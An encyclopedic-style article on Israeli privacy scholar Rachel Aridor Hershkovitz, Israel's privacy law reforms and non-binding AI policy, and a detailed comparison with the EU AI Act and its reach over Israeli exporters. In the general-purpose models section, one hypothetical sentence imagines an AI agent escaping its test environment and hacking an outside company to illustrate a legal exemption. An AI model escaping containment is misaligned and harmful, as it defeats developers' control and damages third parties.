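# Rachel Aridor Hershkovitz, the EU AI Act and the lessons for Israel

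## Rachel Aridor Hershkovitz and her work on technology law

Rachel Aridor Hershkovitz is an Israeli legal scholar who works on privacy, cybersecurity and the regulation of technology. She is a senior researcher at the Israel Democracy Institute (IDI), an independent research institute in Jerusalem that drafts reforms and advises ministries and the Knesset, Israel's parliament. She focuses on personal data law, and has spent years comparing Israel's law in that field with the European Union's. The same comparison can now be made for artificial intelligence, because the EU has a comprehensive AI statute and Israel does not.

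The EU AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, sets duties for AI according to the risk of its use. The greater the potential harm to society, the stricter the obligations, up to an outright ban, as the lawyer Eyal Brook summarizes it in *Regulation After the Revolution*, a guide by the law firm S. Horowitz. Separate rules cover general-purpose models, such as large language models, which can perform many tasks and go into many products. Israel relies instead on soft law, meaning non-binding principles, guidance and voluntary standards, and on sectoral regulation, in which the regulator of each field, such as banking or health, sets its rules. The government's December 2023 policy combines the two, according to *Proactive caution*, published by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, and a regulatory tracker by the law firm Morrison Foerster. One product of the sectoral method is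 the Bank of Israel's *בינה מלאכותית בסקטור הפיננסי* (2025), the final report of an interministerial team on AI in the financial sector.

The European law matters to Israel because Israeli technology companies sell abroad, and high-tech accounts for 18% of the country's GDP, according to Israel Innovation Authority figures cited by IAPP. The lawyer Philip Radlanski told the business daily Calcalist that the Act has significant implications for Israeli firms with clients in the EU. His firm, Greenberg Traurig, summarised the interview in *Dr. Philip Radlanski Featured in Calcalist on How the EU AI Act* (2025). The government also aims for a regulatory environment that encourages responsible innovation and stays compatible with international regulation and standards, according to the Israel Innovation Authority's *AI National Program* (2025).

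### Training and research areas

Aridor Hershkovitz took her master's degree at New York University, where she specialised in intellectual property and antitrust. In her doctoral dissertation at the University of Haifa, she examined which regulatory tools best protect cybersecurity. She compared regulation in the United States and England, and studied why the public and private sectors need to cooperate and how they can. States face much the same choice with AI when they decide what to require by law and what to leave to cooperation with industry.

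Her staff page at the Israel Democracy Institute, *Dr. Rachel Aridor-Hershkovitz*, lists six research areas: information and technology policy, digital privacy, the regulation of cybersecurity, the regulation of social networks, the secondary use of medical data and, last, the challenges of AI. She has also worked on access to government information, surveillance malware, employee monitoring and SLAPP suits, which are lawsuits that powerful plaintiffs bring to silence critics. *Dr. Rachel Aridor Hershkovitz*, her author page at the internet regulation journal Internet Policy Review, has a shorter biography that lists privacy, cybersecurity and "phygital" (mixed physical and digital) reality, but not AI. English sources spell her surname with and without a hyphen; in Hebrew she publishes as רחל ארידור הרשקוביץ.

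### The 2019 privacy bill

Israel's Privacy Protection Law dates from 1981. Aridor Hershkovitz (2026) recounts in *Reforming Privacy Law in Israel* that the lawmakers who wrote the law's chapter on databases had in mind the details a political party collects door to door, or the notes a doctor adds to a patient's file. The Knesset passed no substantial amendment between 2007 and August 2024, and by her account the law stayed suited to the technology of 2007, the year Apple launched the iPhone. Meanwhile, the EU adopted the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in 2016, and Japan, South Korea and California revised their own laws under its influence.

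That same year IDI assembled a team of experts from academia, industry, civil society and the public sector to work on a replacement. The result was a complete draft statute, *Privacy Protection Bill, 2019-5779* (Aridor-Hershkovitz and Shwartz Altshuler, 2019), which drew mainly on European experience and was published in Hebrew and English. Aridor Hershkovitz's co-author, Tehilla Shwartz Altshuler, heads IDI's programme on democracy in the digital age. The bill itself never became law, but according to Aridor Hershkovitz it was the main basis for a private bill that the Knesset member Gilad Kariv submitted in 2022.

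She also wrote a supplement to the bill on her own, a comparative review dated 28 August 2019 that deals with security services that process personal data (Aridor Hershkovitz, 2019, in *הצעת חוק הגנת הפרטיות, התשע"ט-2019*). The EU leaves national security to its member states, so the GDPR does not govern such services. But when the European Commission considers an adequacy decision, its finding that a foreign country protects personal data well enough for data to flow there without extra safeguards, it also looks at how far that country's security bodies intrude on privacy. The EU's Court of Justice held in the *Schrems* case that the foreign protection must be essentially equivalent to Europe's own.

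In mid-March 2020 the Israeli government asked the General Security Service, or Shin Bet, to help trace coronavirus infections. The service searched its database of communications metadata, reconstructed the routes of confirmed carriers and gave the Health Ministry lists of people who had been near them. According to the Israel Democracy Institute's *Democracy in the Digital Age Program*, no other democratic country had used such a measure. Aridor Hershkovitz was among those who opposed using this tracing to enforce quarantine, again drawing a comparison with other countries to argue that Israel stood alone among Western democracies.

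### Amendment 13 and the European yardstick

Amendment 13 to the Privacy Protection Law did pass, and has been in force since August 2025. The Knesset's Constitution Committee worked on it for about eight months during the war that followed 7 October 2023, and Aridor Hershkovitz attended most of the sessions. She describes three camps. The Justice Ministry wanted a partial amendment and promised that substantive reform would follow. The Privacy Protection Authority, the regulator, wanted enforcement powers quickly. The committee tried to bring Israeli law as close as it could to the European model without overburdening small and medium-sized businesses. She praises the officials for listening to outside experts, but regrets that the committee's chairman, Simcha Rothman, was often the only legislator present.

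Aridor Hershkovitz has a mixed view of Amendment 13. It updated the law's key terms, narrowed the duty to register databases, required certain bodies to appoint a privacy officer and gave the regulator stronger sanctions, but it left the rules on what organisations may do with data largely unchanged. She argues that widening the law without substantially updating those rules creates uncertainty, burdens business and could even weaken privacy in practice. Her own bill had gone further, so she writes as an advocate as well as a scholar.

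In her view, the most serious gap is that consent remains the only ground on which an organisation can justify an intrusion on privacy. People click through consent requests without understanding them, and one person's consent often exposes information about others. A driver who reports an accident to an insurer, for example, hands over details of other drivers and witnesses, and a person who submits genetic data reveals information about their whole family. She would add other legal grounds, as European law does, and a right to withdraw consent at any time. The right to withdraw would support the use of those other grounds, because a company that knows customers can withdraw consent will look for another lawful ground before asking for it. For an opposing view, she points readers to the Israeli privacy scholar Michael Birnhack, who defends consent and individual control.

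Israeli law is sometimes stricter than European law. It allows data to be used only for the purpose for which the database exists. The GDPR allows use for another purpose if it is close enough to the original one, after an assessment of the link between the purposes, the sensitivity of the data and the consequences for the person. Aridor Hershkovitz gives the example of researchers who study Crohn's disease and find correlations that might reveal bowel cancer early. The Israeli rule would bar them from using the data for that second purpose. She prefers the European rule partly because AI makes it even harder to know, when data is collected, what it will later be useful for.

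Her proposed right to an explanation is more directly relevant to AI. The GDPR prohibits, with exceptions, decisions that significantly affect a person and are based solely on automated processing. Scholars disagree about whether it also gives that person a right to an explanation. Her proposal would make the right explicit in Israeli law, allowing anyone whose rights are affected by a decision based wholly or mostly on automated processing to demand a proportionate explanation. The word "mostly" makes her proposal broader than the GDPR's "solely", because it would also cover decisions in which a human official played a small part.

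She also departs from the GDPR on other points. Her proposed right to move personal data from one service to another is broader than the European one, though a minister could exempt young or small companies. Her proposed right to object to processing is narrower. For data brokers, she draws on California's law, which requires them to register every year regardless of how many people their files cover. Amendment 13 requires them to register only once, and only if their files cover more than 10,000 people. She would drop the duty to notify the regulator of very large sensitive databases and have companies assess the effects on privacy themselves, from the development stage onwards. She concludes that any further reform should draw on Europe's experience with the GDPR and suit Israeli conditions. These proposals would bring Israeli law close to European data law, with changes, but they do not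 establish her view of the AI Act.

### Her writing on AI

Aridor Hershkovitz's publications deal with AI mostly through data protection. She comes closest to judging European AI law in the March 2026 paper, where she writes that Europe's comprehensive legislation sets an international benchmark for protecting personal data and for uses of AI. She does not name the AI Act in that passage, and then turns to amendments to the privacy law.

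In 2025 she and Shwartz Altshuler wrote two opinions responding to drafts by the Privacy Protection Authority. The first, of 23 March, concerns consent in privacy law. The second, of 3 August, concerns the authority's draft guidance on how the Privacy Protection Law applies to AI systems, and is the item on her list closest to AI regulation itself. She returned to that draft in her 2026 paper. The authority held that an organisation's notice to people whose data it collects must also cover matters the statute doesn't mention, such as the risks of processing the data with AI. Aridor Hershkovitz wants lawmakers to re-examine what such a notice must contain and how to keep it short, so that it makes the processing more transparent and doesn't become paperwork that nobody reads.

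Her longest treatment of an AI application is *The Algorithmic Campaign* (March 2026), in which Aridor Hershkovitz and Shwartz Altshuler (2026) examine how Israeli parties could use personal data and AI ahead of the elections to the 26th Knesset. They describe a campaign that collects data on voters, analyses it to infer their traits and leanings, and sends each voter a tailored message. Most of this happens without the voter's knowledge, which in their view threatens free choice as well as privacy. The paper explains what Amendment 13 means for parties and for the operators of election apps, makes recommendations to the Privacy Protection Authority and the chair of the Central Elections Committee, and ends with a questionnaire parties can use to check their own compliance.

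The same paper gives a cautionary example about European rules. All the German parties used political microtargeting on Facebook in the 2021 election, which led to complaints that they had broken the GDPR's ban on using data about political opinions. Aridor Hershkovitz and Shwartz Altshuler report that the parties continued in 2025 but estimated voters' leanings from other data, such as their favourite bands. One case from one country proves little about the GDPR as a whole, but it shows that Aridor Hershkovitz and her co-author look at what happens to a European rule after it is adopted.

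No comparison of the EU AI Act with Israel's AI policy under her name has come to light.

### Who wrote the institute's AI texts

Aridor Hershkovitz's colleagues, above all Shwartz Altshuler, wrote IDI's main texts on AI regulation. In *The Algorithmic Campaign*, Shwartz Altshuler's biography mentions a focus on AI regulation, while Aridor Hershkovitz's lists privacy, cybersecurity, social networks and phygital reality. IDI's publication of a text also does not establish that she shares its views, since both 2026 papers carry a notice that their contents do not necessarily reflect the institute's position.

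The text most relevant to the choice between Israeli and European approaches is an opinion to the science ministry dated 24 December 2022. *חוות דעת בעניין מסמך עקרונות מדיניות, רגולציה ואתיקה בתחום הבינה המלאכותית* (Shwartz Altshuler, Freiman and colleagues, 2022) responded to the ministry's draft AI policy and argued for legislation. Its four signatories were Tehilla Shwartz Altshuler, Amir Cahane, Gadi Perl and Ori Freiman. Perl and Shwartz Altshuler applied the argument to medical AI in an opinion to the Health Ministry dated 19 January 2023, the Israel Democracy Institute's *עקרונות מנחים לפיתוח טכנולוגיות מבוססות בינה מלאכותית* (2023), which they signed with Daniella Gilboa, the chief executive of the company AIVF.

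*Human, Machine, State* (Shwartz Altshuler and Cahane, 2023), the institute's book on the subject, discusses the advantages of AI and the fears it raises, particularly when public authorities use it. Perl and Shwartz Altshuler had published a model for algorithmic transparency the year before. *מדריך לאימוץ טכנולוגיות חדשות על ידי רשויות השלטון בישראל* (Shwartz Altshuler, December 2024) is a practical guide for public bodies that adopt new technologies.

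## The EU AI Act and Israel's approach compared

Israel's draft AI policy, which Shwartz Altshuler and colleagues criticised in December 2022, contained no binding rules, and neither did the final version a year later. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, bans some uses, sets strict requirements for high-risk systems, requires disclosure for some others and leaves the rest alone. The Council and the Parliament added a chapter on general-purpose models to the Commission's 2021 proposal, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025).

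### Israel's policy papers and later measures

Israel's science ministry opened its draft principles to public comment on 30 October 2022. The ministry saw no need for AI-specific legislation at the time but left open whether it would be needed once the field had developed further, according to *Israel's New AI Policy*, an Israel Tech Policy Institute primer written soon after the final version came out. The minister, Ofir Akunis, endorsed the final version on 13 December 2023, according to the IAPP, and the ministry announced it four days later.

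The 2023 policy addresses regulators, not companies. Under it, each industry's regulator should take the lead, act only where there is a concrete need, and stay as close as possible to the leading international rules. Regulators should match any rule to the level of risk, move gradually with pilots and sandboxes (supervised trials of new products), prefer soft tools where suitable, and consult experts and the public. Israel's approach is therefore risk-based too, but it leaves each regulator to work out which uses are risky in its own industry, whereas European legislators wrote them down.

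Six ethical principles, adapted from the OECD's 2019 recommendation on AI, accompany the regulatory ones: respect for fundamental rights, equality, transparency, reliability and safety, accountability, and the use of trustworthy AI to promote growth and Israeli leadership in innovation. The Israel Tech Policy Institute says that some of these, especially the last, are closer to goals than to ethics.

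The policy proposed a government knowledge and coordination centre that would advise regulators and run a forum for them. The centre's steering committee would include officials from the science, justice and finance ministries and the head of the Privacy Protection Authority. Regulators would map how their industries use AI. When the institute published its primer, the government had barely begun to staff the centre and had not allocated the money for it.

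Israel's policy covers only the private sector; a separate committee was to deal with the public service. The EU Act covers both sectors, and many of the uses it treats as high-risk, such as decisions on welfare benefits or asylum, are mostly carried out by public authorities.

Israel's later measures have mainly been plans and appointments. The national programme that the Israel Innovation Authority published in May 2025 includes regulatory sandboxes. In October 2025 Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu appointed Erez Askal, a former intelligence officer, as the country's first AI chief, and on 16 June 2026 the government approved a wide-ranging set of AI policies. The Jerusalem Post's *Israel attempts to catch up in AI* reports that Askal's bureau wants regulation that brings order to the field without stifling innovation. *Israel AI Directorate unveils modest national plan*, in the business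 daily Globes, counts the bureau's plan as the fourth since 2019 and criticises it for not addressing a supercomputer, an Israeli language model or the electricity shortage.

Israel's nearest thing to a new binding law is a cybersecurity bill, the draft National Cyber Protection Law. It would require essential organisations in communications, energy, healthcare, hazardous materials and water to meet baseline security standards, according to law.co.il's *Israel Publishes Draft Bill on National Cyber Protection* (2026). The bill is the government's third attempt at such a law in recent years. In June 2026 the Knesset unanimously approved it in the first of three readings, according to i24NEWS's *Israel adopts a cybersecurity law in its first reading* (2026). The bill overlaps only slightly with the AI Act, which also requires high-risk systems to be secure. The Israeli bill might require a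 hospital to protect its network, but it would not require the hospital to check whether its diagnostic AI is accurate for its patients.

### The Act's timetable after the Digital Omnibus

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Its bans have applied since 2 February 2025, its duties for general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, and most of the rest, including the transparency duties, since 2 August 2026. The duties for high-risk systems were also due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them days before the deadline.

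The postponement became law through the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026, and the Council followed on 29 June. The text was published in the Official Journal on 24 July as the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) and took effect three days later. The rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring now apply from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned, and those for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028, a year late.

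Missing technical standards were a main reason. A company that follows a harmonised standard, one the EU has endorsed for a particular law, is presumed to comply with the matching legal requirement. The Commission asked two European standards bodies for these standards in May 2023. They missed the April 2025 deadline and an extended one that August. One standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, and the European Parliament's researchers list the rest as still under development. The new legal dates don't depend on the standards, so companies could again face a deadline without finished standards in 2027.

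The Omnibus also kept a rule that favours existing products. A provider that lawfully puts a system on the EU market before the relevant date can go on selling that type and model without meeting the high-risk duties, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. A recruitment tool that first goes on sale in November 2027 could therefore stay on the market for years without meeting them. Systems meant for public authorities must meet the duties by 2 August 2030 at the latest.

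### Prohibited practices

Article 5 of the Act bans uses of AI that the EU considers incompatible with its values. One is social scoring, which means rating people over time by their behaviour or personal traits, when the score leads to unjustified treatment or to harm in an unrelated part of life. The Commission's 2021 proposal applied this ban only to public authorities and those acting for them, but the final Act also applies it to companies. Companies may not scrape facial images indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras to build recognition databases. Employers and schools may not use AI to infer people's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. A company that breaks any of these bans can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

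The most contested ban concerns the police. They may not use AI to identify people at a distance, in real time, in public places, for example by running live camera footage through facial recognition. There are three exceptions:

- to search for missing people and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation
- to prevent a specific and imminent threat to life, or a terrorist attack
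- to find a suspect in one of a list of serious crimes, if the crime carries a maximum sentence of at least four years

Even then, the member state's own law must allow such use, and a court or independent authority must authorise each use in advance. In an urgent case the police can begin first and apply within 24 hours. If the authority refuses, they must stop and delete the data. The Act classes searching recorded footage as high-risk rather than banning it. It does not apply to systems used exclusively for defence or national security.

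The Omnibus added two bans, which have applied since 2 December 2026. They cover AI that produces child sexual abuse material, and AI that produces realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. Nudification apps prompted the second ban. A provider breaks these rules if it designs a system for the purpose, or if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and it has not taken reasonable measures to prevent them. A user breaks them only by setting out to make such material. A general image generator with poor safeguards can therefore be illegal to sell in the EU but legal to use for ordinary pictures.

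Israel has no equivalent list. Shwartz Altshuler and colleagues had urged the ministry to adopt at least the proposed European bans on social scoring and on live biometric identification by police, with exceptions only for national security. A non-binding policy could not impose such bans. Existing law covers some of the same conduct, but usually after the event and by acting against the person who misused the tool. Since 2014, for example, Israel's Prevention of Sexual Harassment Law has made it an offence to publish a sexual image of someone without consent where this is likely to humiliate them. That law applies to whoever publishes the image, whereas the new European ban also applies to the company that supplies the software.

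### High-risk systems

An AI system can become high-risk under Article 6 in two ways. It may be a safety component of a product that already needs an independent safety assessment under EU law, or be such a product itself. Or it may serve one of the purposes in Annex III, which spans eight areas:

- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education
- employment
- essential services, including credit and welfare benefits
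- policing
- migration and border control
- courts and elections

A system in one of these areas falls outside the category if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it only performs a narrow procedural task. The provider must document this assessment, and systems that profile individuals are never exempt.

Under the EU AI Act, the provider of software that ranks job applicants must identify and reduce the risks to applicants, and keep doing so for as long as the software is in use. The training data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. Before selling the software, the provider must write technical documentation that lets an authority judge compliance. The software must keep logs automatically, reach an appropriate level of accuracy and withstand attacks. Its design must also let a human supervisor understand its limits, disregard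 a ranking and stop the system.

The employer, as deployer, must follow the provider's instructions, assign a competent person to oversee the system, keep its logs for at least six months and tell applicants that it is using the system. Public bodies, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance, must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before they start using the system.

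The Omnibus kept this structure but loosened some of its rules. AI that only assists users or improves a product's performance no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. Smaller companies can use simplified documentation. Providers and deployers may now process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Previously, only providers of high-risk systems could do so.

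For machinery, the European Union has moved to what it calls a "sectoral approach". The Commission will write the AI requirements into the existing machinery law, and they must protect people as well as the Act does. This brings European machinery law closer to Israel's method. But European machine makers will still face binding requirements by August 2028, while an Israeli regulator may decide that guidance is enough.

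Israel's Employment (Equal Opportunities) Law of 1988 forbids employers to discriminate against job applicants on grounds such as sex, age, religion or nationality, whether a manager or a program ranks the candidates. But applicants must first suspect discrimination, which is hard when they cannot see the ranking or know that software produced it. The EU AI Act requires the software's provider to look for bias before anyone applies.

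Israeli regulators have done more preparatory work in finance than in other sectors. An interministerial team identified bias, misuse of data and lack of transparency as risks and favoured flexible rules for the sector, according to *Artificial Intelligence in the Financial Sector* (2025), an entry in the OECD's database of AI policies. *AI Regulation in Israel* (2025), by the certification company Nemko, explains that companies in other sectors have to piece together their obligations from privacy law and each regulator's guidance.

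Shwartz Altshuler and colleagues saw a weakness in this arrangement that also affects the sandboxes. A sandbox attracts companies because it relieves them of some legal requirements while they test a product, so they have little reason to enter one if few requirements exist. In the EU, where every member state must have a sandbox running by August 2027, the duties for high-risk AI systems give companies a reason to enter.

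The Act and Aridor Hershkovitz's proposal for Israeli privacy law both include a right to an explanation, but they cover different decisions. Article 86 of the Act lets people demand an explanation of a decision that significantly affects them if an organisation based it on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III. The organisation must explain what part the system played and the main elements of the decision. Her proposal would cover decisions in any field, but only where automated processing did all or most of the work. A bank officer who weighs a credit score against several other factors might therefore owe the customer an explanation under the Act but not under her proposal. A largely automated decision in a field outside Annex III might require an explanation under her proposal but not under the Act.

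### Transparency duties

Article 50 applies to some systems whatever their level of risk. Providers must make sure people know when they are dealing with a chatbot or another AI system, unless this is obvious. Anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deepfake must disclose that the content is artificial, and organisations that use emotion recognition must inform the people exposed to it. Providers of generative AI must mark its output in a form that software can detect.

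These duties took effect on 2 August 2026. The Omnibus gave providers of generative systems already on the market until 2 December to introduce the marking. The delay did not extend to chatbots or deepfakes, as AKOS, the Slovenian communications regulator, notes in *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*.

Israel's 2023 policy includes transparency and notice among its ethical principles, but nobody can enforce them directly. The closest binding duty is the notice organisations must give when they ask people for personal data. The Privacy Protection Authority wants that notice to cover the risks of AI processing, a position Aridor Hershkovitz asked lawmakers to re-examine. Even a broad reading of this duty would leave much of Article 50 without an Israeli counterpart, because the viewer of a synthetic video has usually provided no data and so receives no notice.

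### General-purpose models

The chapter on general-purpose models imposes duties on providers even before a model has a specific use. Providers must write technical documentation, give information about the model to companies that build products on it, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless their models pose a systemic risk. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

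Systemic risk, in the Act's sense, comes from the most capable models, whose effects could spread across the whole EU market. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. A common approximation multiplies the number of parameters (the values a model learns) by the number of tokens (the word fragments it trains on), and then by six. A model with 100 billion parameters and 17 trillion tokens would land just above the line:

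6 × 10^11 × 1.7 × 10^13 ≈ 1.02 × 10^25

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. The provider can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size, and the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. The threshold is a proxy for capability, and it can miss models that become more capable through better methods instead of more computation.

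Providers of these models must also evaluate them, including through adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. They must assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models and the hardware they run on against intrusion. Many providers follow a code of practice to show that they comply. The European Parliament's researchers caution that the code, unlike a harmonised standard, gives no presumption of compliance. As of October 2026, the Commission had not yet requested standards for these models.

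The Commission has been able to enforce this chapter since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order a provider to reduce risks or withdraw the model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Omnibus also gave the Commission's AI Office sole authority over most AI systems whose provider also built the underlying model, and over those inside very large online platforms. For these systems, the Office can inspect business premises in the EU and impose daily penalties.

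The Act exempts research and testing done before a product reaches the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. If an AI agent escaped from its closed test environment and hacked an outside company, the developer could argue that the exemption covered the test, and the Commission could answer that the test was no longer closed.

Israel has nothing comparable to this chapter, and the gap is hard to close because Israel regulates AI by sector. A bank regulator can set conditions for how a bank uses a language model, but the model's developer doesn't belong to any one sector. The government has addressed the related question of copyright. ETO AGORA's *Israel's Policy on Artificial Intelligence*, an entry in an archive of AI laws and policies, mentions a legal opinion on intellectual property and large models. In that opinion, from December 2022, the Justice Ministry concluded that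 existing law generally lets developers train on protected works. The EU Act, by contrast, requires paperwork from developers in this area.

The table below lists the closest Israeli rule for each part of the Act.

| Part of the Act | EU duty, as of December 2026 | Nearest Israeli rule | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | Bans in force since February 2025; two more since 2 December 2026 | Privacy law; criminal law on publishing sexual images | No list of banned AI uses; the law mostly acts after harm and against the user |
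| High-risk systems | Risk management, data quality, documentation, human oversight and accuracy, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Equality and privacy law; guidance from sector regulators | No general duty to test or document a system before use |
| Transparency | Disclosure of chatbots and deepfakes, and marking of AI output, since August 2026 | Notice when collecting personal data; a non-binding transparency principle | No general duty to label AI content or disclose a chatbot |
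| General-purpose models | Documentation and copyright duties since August 2025; extra duties for models with systemic risk | Justice Ministry opinion on copyright and training | No duties specific to developers of these models and no regulator for them |

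## How EU rules reach Israeli companies

The EU AI Act applies directly to Israeli companies' sales in Europe, so Israel's lack of a general AI law makes little difference to those sales. Under Article 2, the Act can cover a company outside the EU if it sells AI systems there or if its customers use the systems' results there.

### Selling into the EU, or sending results there

The Act covers any provider that places an AI system or a general-purpose model on the EU market, or puts a system into service there. This applies wherever the provider is established, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2 Scope*. A company places a product on the market when it first supplies the product there in the course of business, even free of charge. A start-up in Haifa with no European office can therefore come under the Act by giving a French customer a free trial.

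The Act also covers providers and deployers outside the EU if the output of their system "is used in the Union". The legislators had outsourcing in mind. A European company might send data to a contractor abroad, who runs a high-risk system there and sends back only the results. The system never reaches the EU market, so without the output rule both companies could avoid the Act.

The reach of this rule is uncertain. *The EU AI Act's extra-territorial scope* (2024) compares it with the GDPR, which covers foreign companies only if they offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour. The AI Act's rule is broader, and its wording is inconsistent. The preamble refers to output "intended to be used" in the EU, but Article 2 does not mention intention. Suppose an Israeli company scores job candidates for an Israeli client, and the client's Dutch subsidiary later uses the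 scores without the company's knowledge. Read literally, Article 2 covers the company, but the preamble suggests it should not be covered. A preamble can help courts interpret an article but cannot override it, so a cautious exporter would assume the broader reading and specify in its contracts where customers may use the results.

Importers and distributors in the supply chain also have duties. An importer is an EU company that brings a foreign provider's system to market under the provider's name. Freshfields describes the distributor as a catch-all for everyone else in the chain, and notes that both roles exist only for AI systems, not for general-purpose models. Israeli defence exporters are largely unaffected, because the Act's military exemption also covers the output of AI systems.

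### The authorised representative and the fines

A provider outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative in the EU, by written mandate, before it makes a high-risk system available there. The amended Act, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires the representative to check that the provider has drawn up the technical documentation and carried out the required assessment, keep the documents for ten years and give them to the authorities on request. If the representative has reason to believe that the provider is breaking the rules, it must end the mandate and tell the authorities why.

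Foreign providers of general-purpose models also need a representative, unless the model is open-source and poses no systemic risk. But as the Act is worded, a company covered only because a customer uses its system's output in the EU doesn't seem to need a representative, since it has not made a system available there.

The maximum fine depends on the breach:

| Breach | Maximum fine |
|---|---|
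| Prohibited practices | €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover |
| Duties for high-risk systems, or transparency duties | €15 million or 3% |
| Incorrect or misleading information given to authorities | €7.5 million or 1% |

The maximum fine is the higher of the two figures for large companies and the lower for small and medium-sized ones, including start-ups. An Israeli start-up with a turnover of €20 million could be fined up to €600,000 for breaching the high-risk duties, while a group with a turnover of €2 billion could be fined up to €60 million. Collecting a fine from a company with no assets in the EU may be difficult, but the authorities can also order its system off the European market, which would still hurt an exporter.

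### One product sold in Berlin and Tel Aviv

If an Israeli firm sells CV-screening software to one employer in Berlin and another in Tel Aviv, the Berlin sale makes the firm the provider of a high-risk system and the Berlin employer its deployer.

The firm must meet the requirements on risk, data, documentation and human oversight. It must also assess whether its product complies, which for recruitment software it can do without an outside body. It then signs a declaration of conformity, attaches the CE marking, registers the system in an EU database and appoints its representative. After the sale, it must monitor how the software performs and report serious incidents. The Berlin employer has the deployer's duties. If it also uses the software to rank its own staff for internal posts, it must inform them and their representatives beforehand.

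Selling through a German reseller would change this division of duties. If the reseller brings the software to market under the Israeli firm's name, it is the importer and must first check that the firm has done the assessment and appointed a representative. If it sells the software under its own brand, it becomes the provider.

The Tel Aviv sale creates no duties under the Act as long as the employer uses the rankings in Israel. This is true even if an applicant lives in Germany, because the output rule depends on where the output is used. But if the employer is hiring for a German subsidiary whose managers use the rankings to choose whom to interview, the Act covers both the employer and the software firm.

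Israeli equality and privacy law still apply to the Tel Aviv sale, but they divide responsibility less clearly. Aridor Hershkovitz points out that the Privacy Protection Law does not specify whether the organisation that controls the data or the one that holds it on its behalf must notify people when data is collected from them. Either could have to pay damages if neither does. The Tel Aviv employer and its software supplier would therefore do well to agree in their contract who will notify people.

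Many firms would build software for screening job applicants on another developer's large language model. The Israeli firm would still be the provider of the screening system, with all of a provider's duties. The documentation that the model's developer must supply would help the firm assess its system but wouldn't replace that assessment, because a model that performs well in general may still rank applicants unfairly.

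The firm could also become the provider of a general-purpose model if it modified the original heavily enough. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 set the threshold at a third of the computation used to train the original. Suppose the firm fine-tunes a model with 100 billion parameters on 100 million tokens of CVs. By the approximation used for the systemic-risk threshold, this takes:

6 × 10^11 × 10^8 = 6 × 10^19 operations

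If training the original took 10^25 operations, the firm would be more than 50,000 times below the threshold. Ordinary fine-tuning would not come close.

A Berlin employer takes on more responsibility if it adapts a general-purpose chatbot to rank CVs instead of using the Israeli product. Ranking CVs is a high-risk purpose, and giving the chatbot that purpose makes the employer a provider under the AI Act.

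The high-risk duties have been postponed to December 2027, so the firm can sell in Berlin without meeting them until then, and for longer if it can use the exemption for existing products. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that one copy lawfully on the EU market before the deadline is enough to qualify. The exemption also covers employers who use the software. Replacing the underlying language model could well count as a significant design change and end the exemption. A firm that depends on another developer's model may have little choice about when to replace it.

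Other duties already apply. If the software also interviews applicants by chatbot, they must be able to tell that they are dealing with AI. The firm also may not offer a feature that infers applicants' emotions from video, because the Commission's February 2025 guidelines (listed in DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*) extend the workplace ban on emotion recognition to recruitment.

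### The precedent from data protection

The GDPR also lets the Berlin employer send its applicants' CVs to servers in Israel without special contract clauses, because the EU recognised Israel's data protection as adequate in 2011. Michael Birnhack, who advised the EU on that recognition, told Globes in 2020 (*Israel's outdated privacy laws jeopardize relations with EU*) that the EU had relied on Israel's promise to amend its privacy law, and that Israel had not kept the promise. At a webinar the same year, the Irish data protection commissioner, Helen Dixon, laughed when asked how Israel had obtained the status and called it a good question.

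Shwartz Altshuler told the same newspaper that Europe's demands involved considerable "colonialism", but that Israel needed to keep the recognition. She argued that large companies could hire lawyers to adapt to the GDPR, but start-ups and university researchers could not.

#### Extra rights for data from Europe

To keep its status, Israel first raised protection for data arriving from Europe. In July 2022 the Justice Ministry was drafting special regulations for data from the European Economic Area (EEA), which consists of the EU, Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein. The lawyers Haim Ravia and Dotan Hammer titled their client update on the dispute *'Legal Apartheid' or 'Necessary Evil'?* (2022). That December, they reported in *Israeli Ministry of Justice Proposes Enhanced Privacy Rights Only for EU Residents* (2022) that privacy experts called it discriminatory to favour Europeans over Israelis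 and wanted the same rights for everyone.

The Knesset's Constitution Committee met them part of the way. The draft it received covered only data from Europe, but in April 2023 the committee and the justice minister agreed to extend the rules to all data in an affected database, according to Meitar's *The Knesset Approves the Privacy Protection Regulations* (2023). The rules took effect in stages, as Pearl Cohen sets out:

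- from 7 August 2023 for newly received European data
- from 7 May 2024 for European data received earlier
- from 1 January 2025 for all other data in the same database

Under the regulations, an organisation must delete data on request if it obtained the data unlawfully or no longer needs it. It must also have procedures for removing unnecessary data and correcting errors, and must let people know who holds their data and why. According to Barnea Lande's *Expanded Application of Privacy Protection Regulations to Data from the EEA*, the rules don't cover data that people in the EEA send to Israel themselves, or data that an Israeli company merely holds on behalf of a European one.

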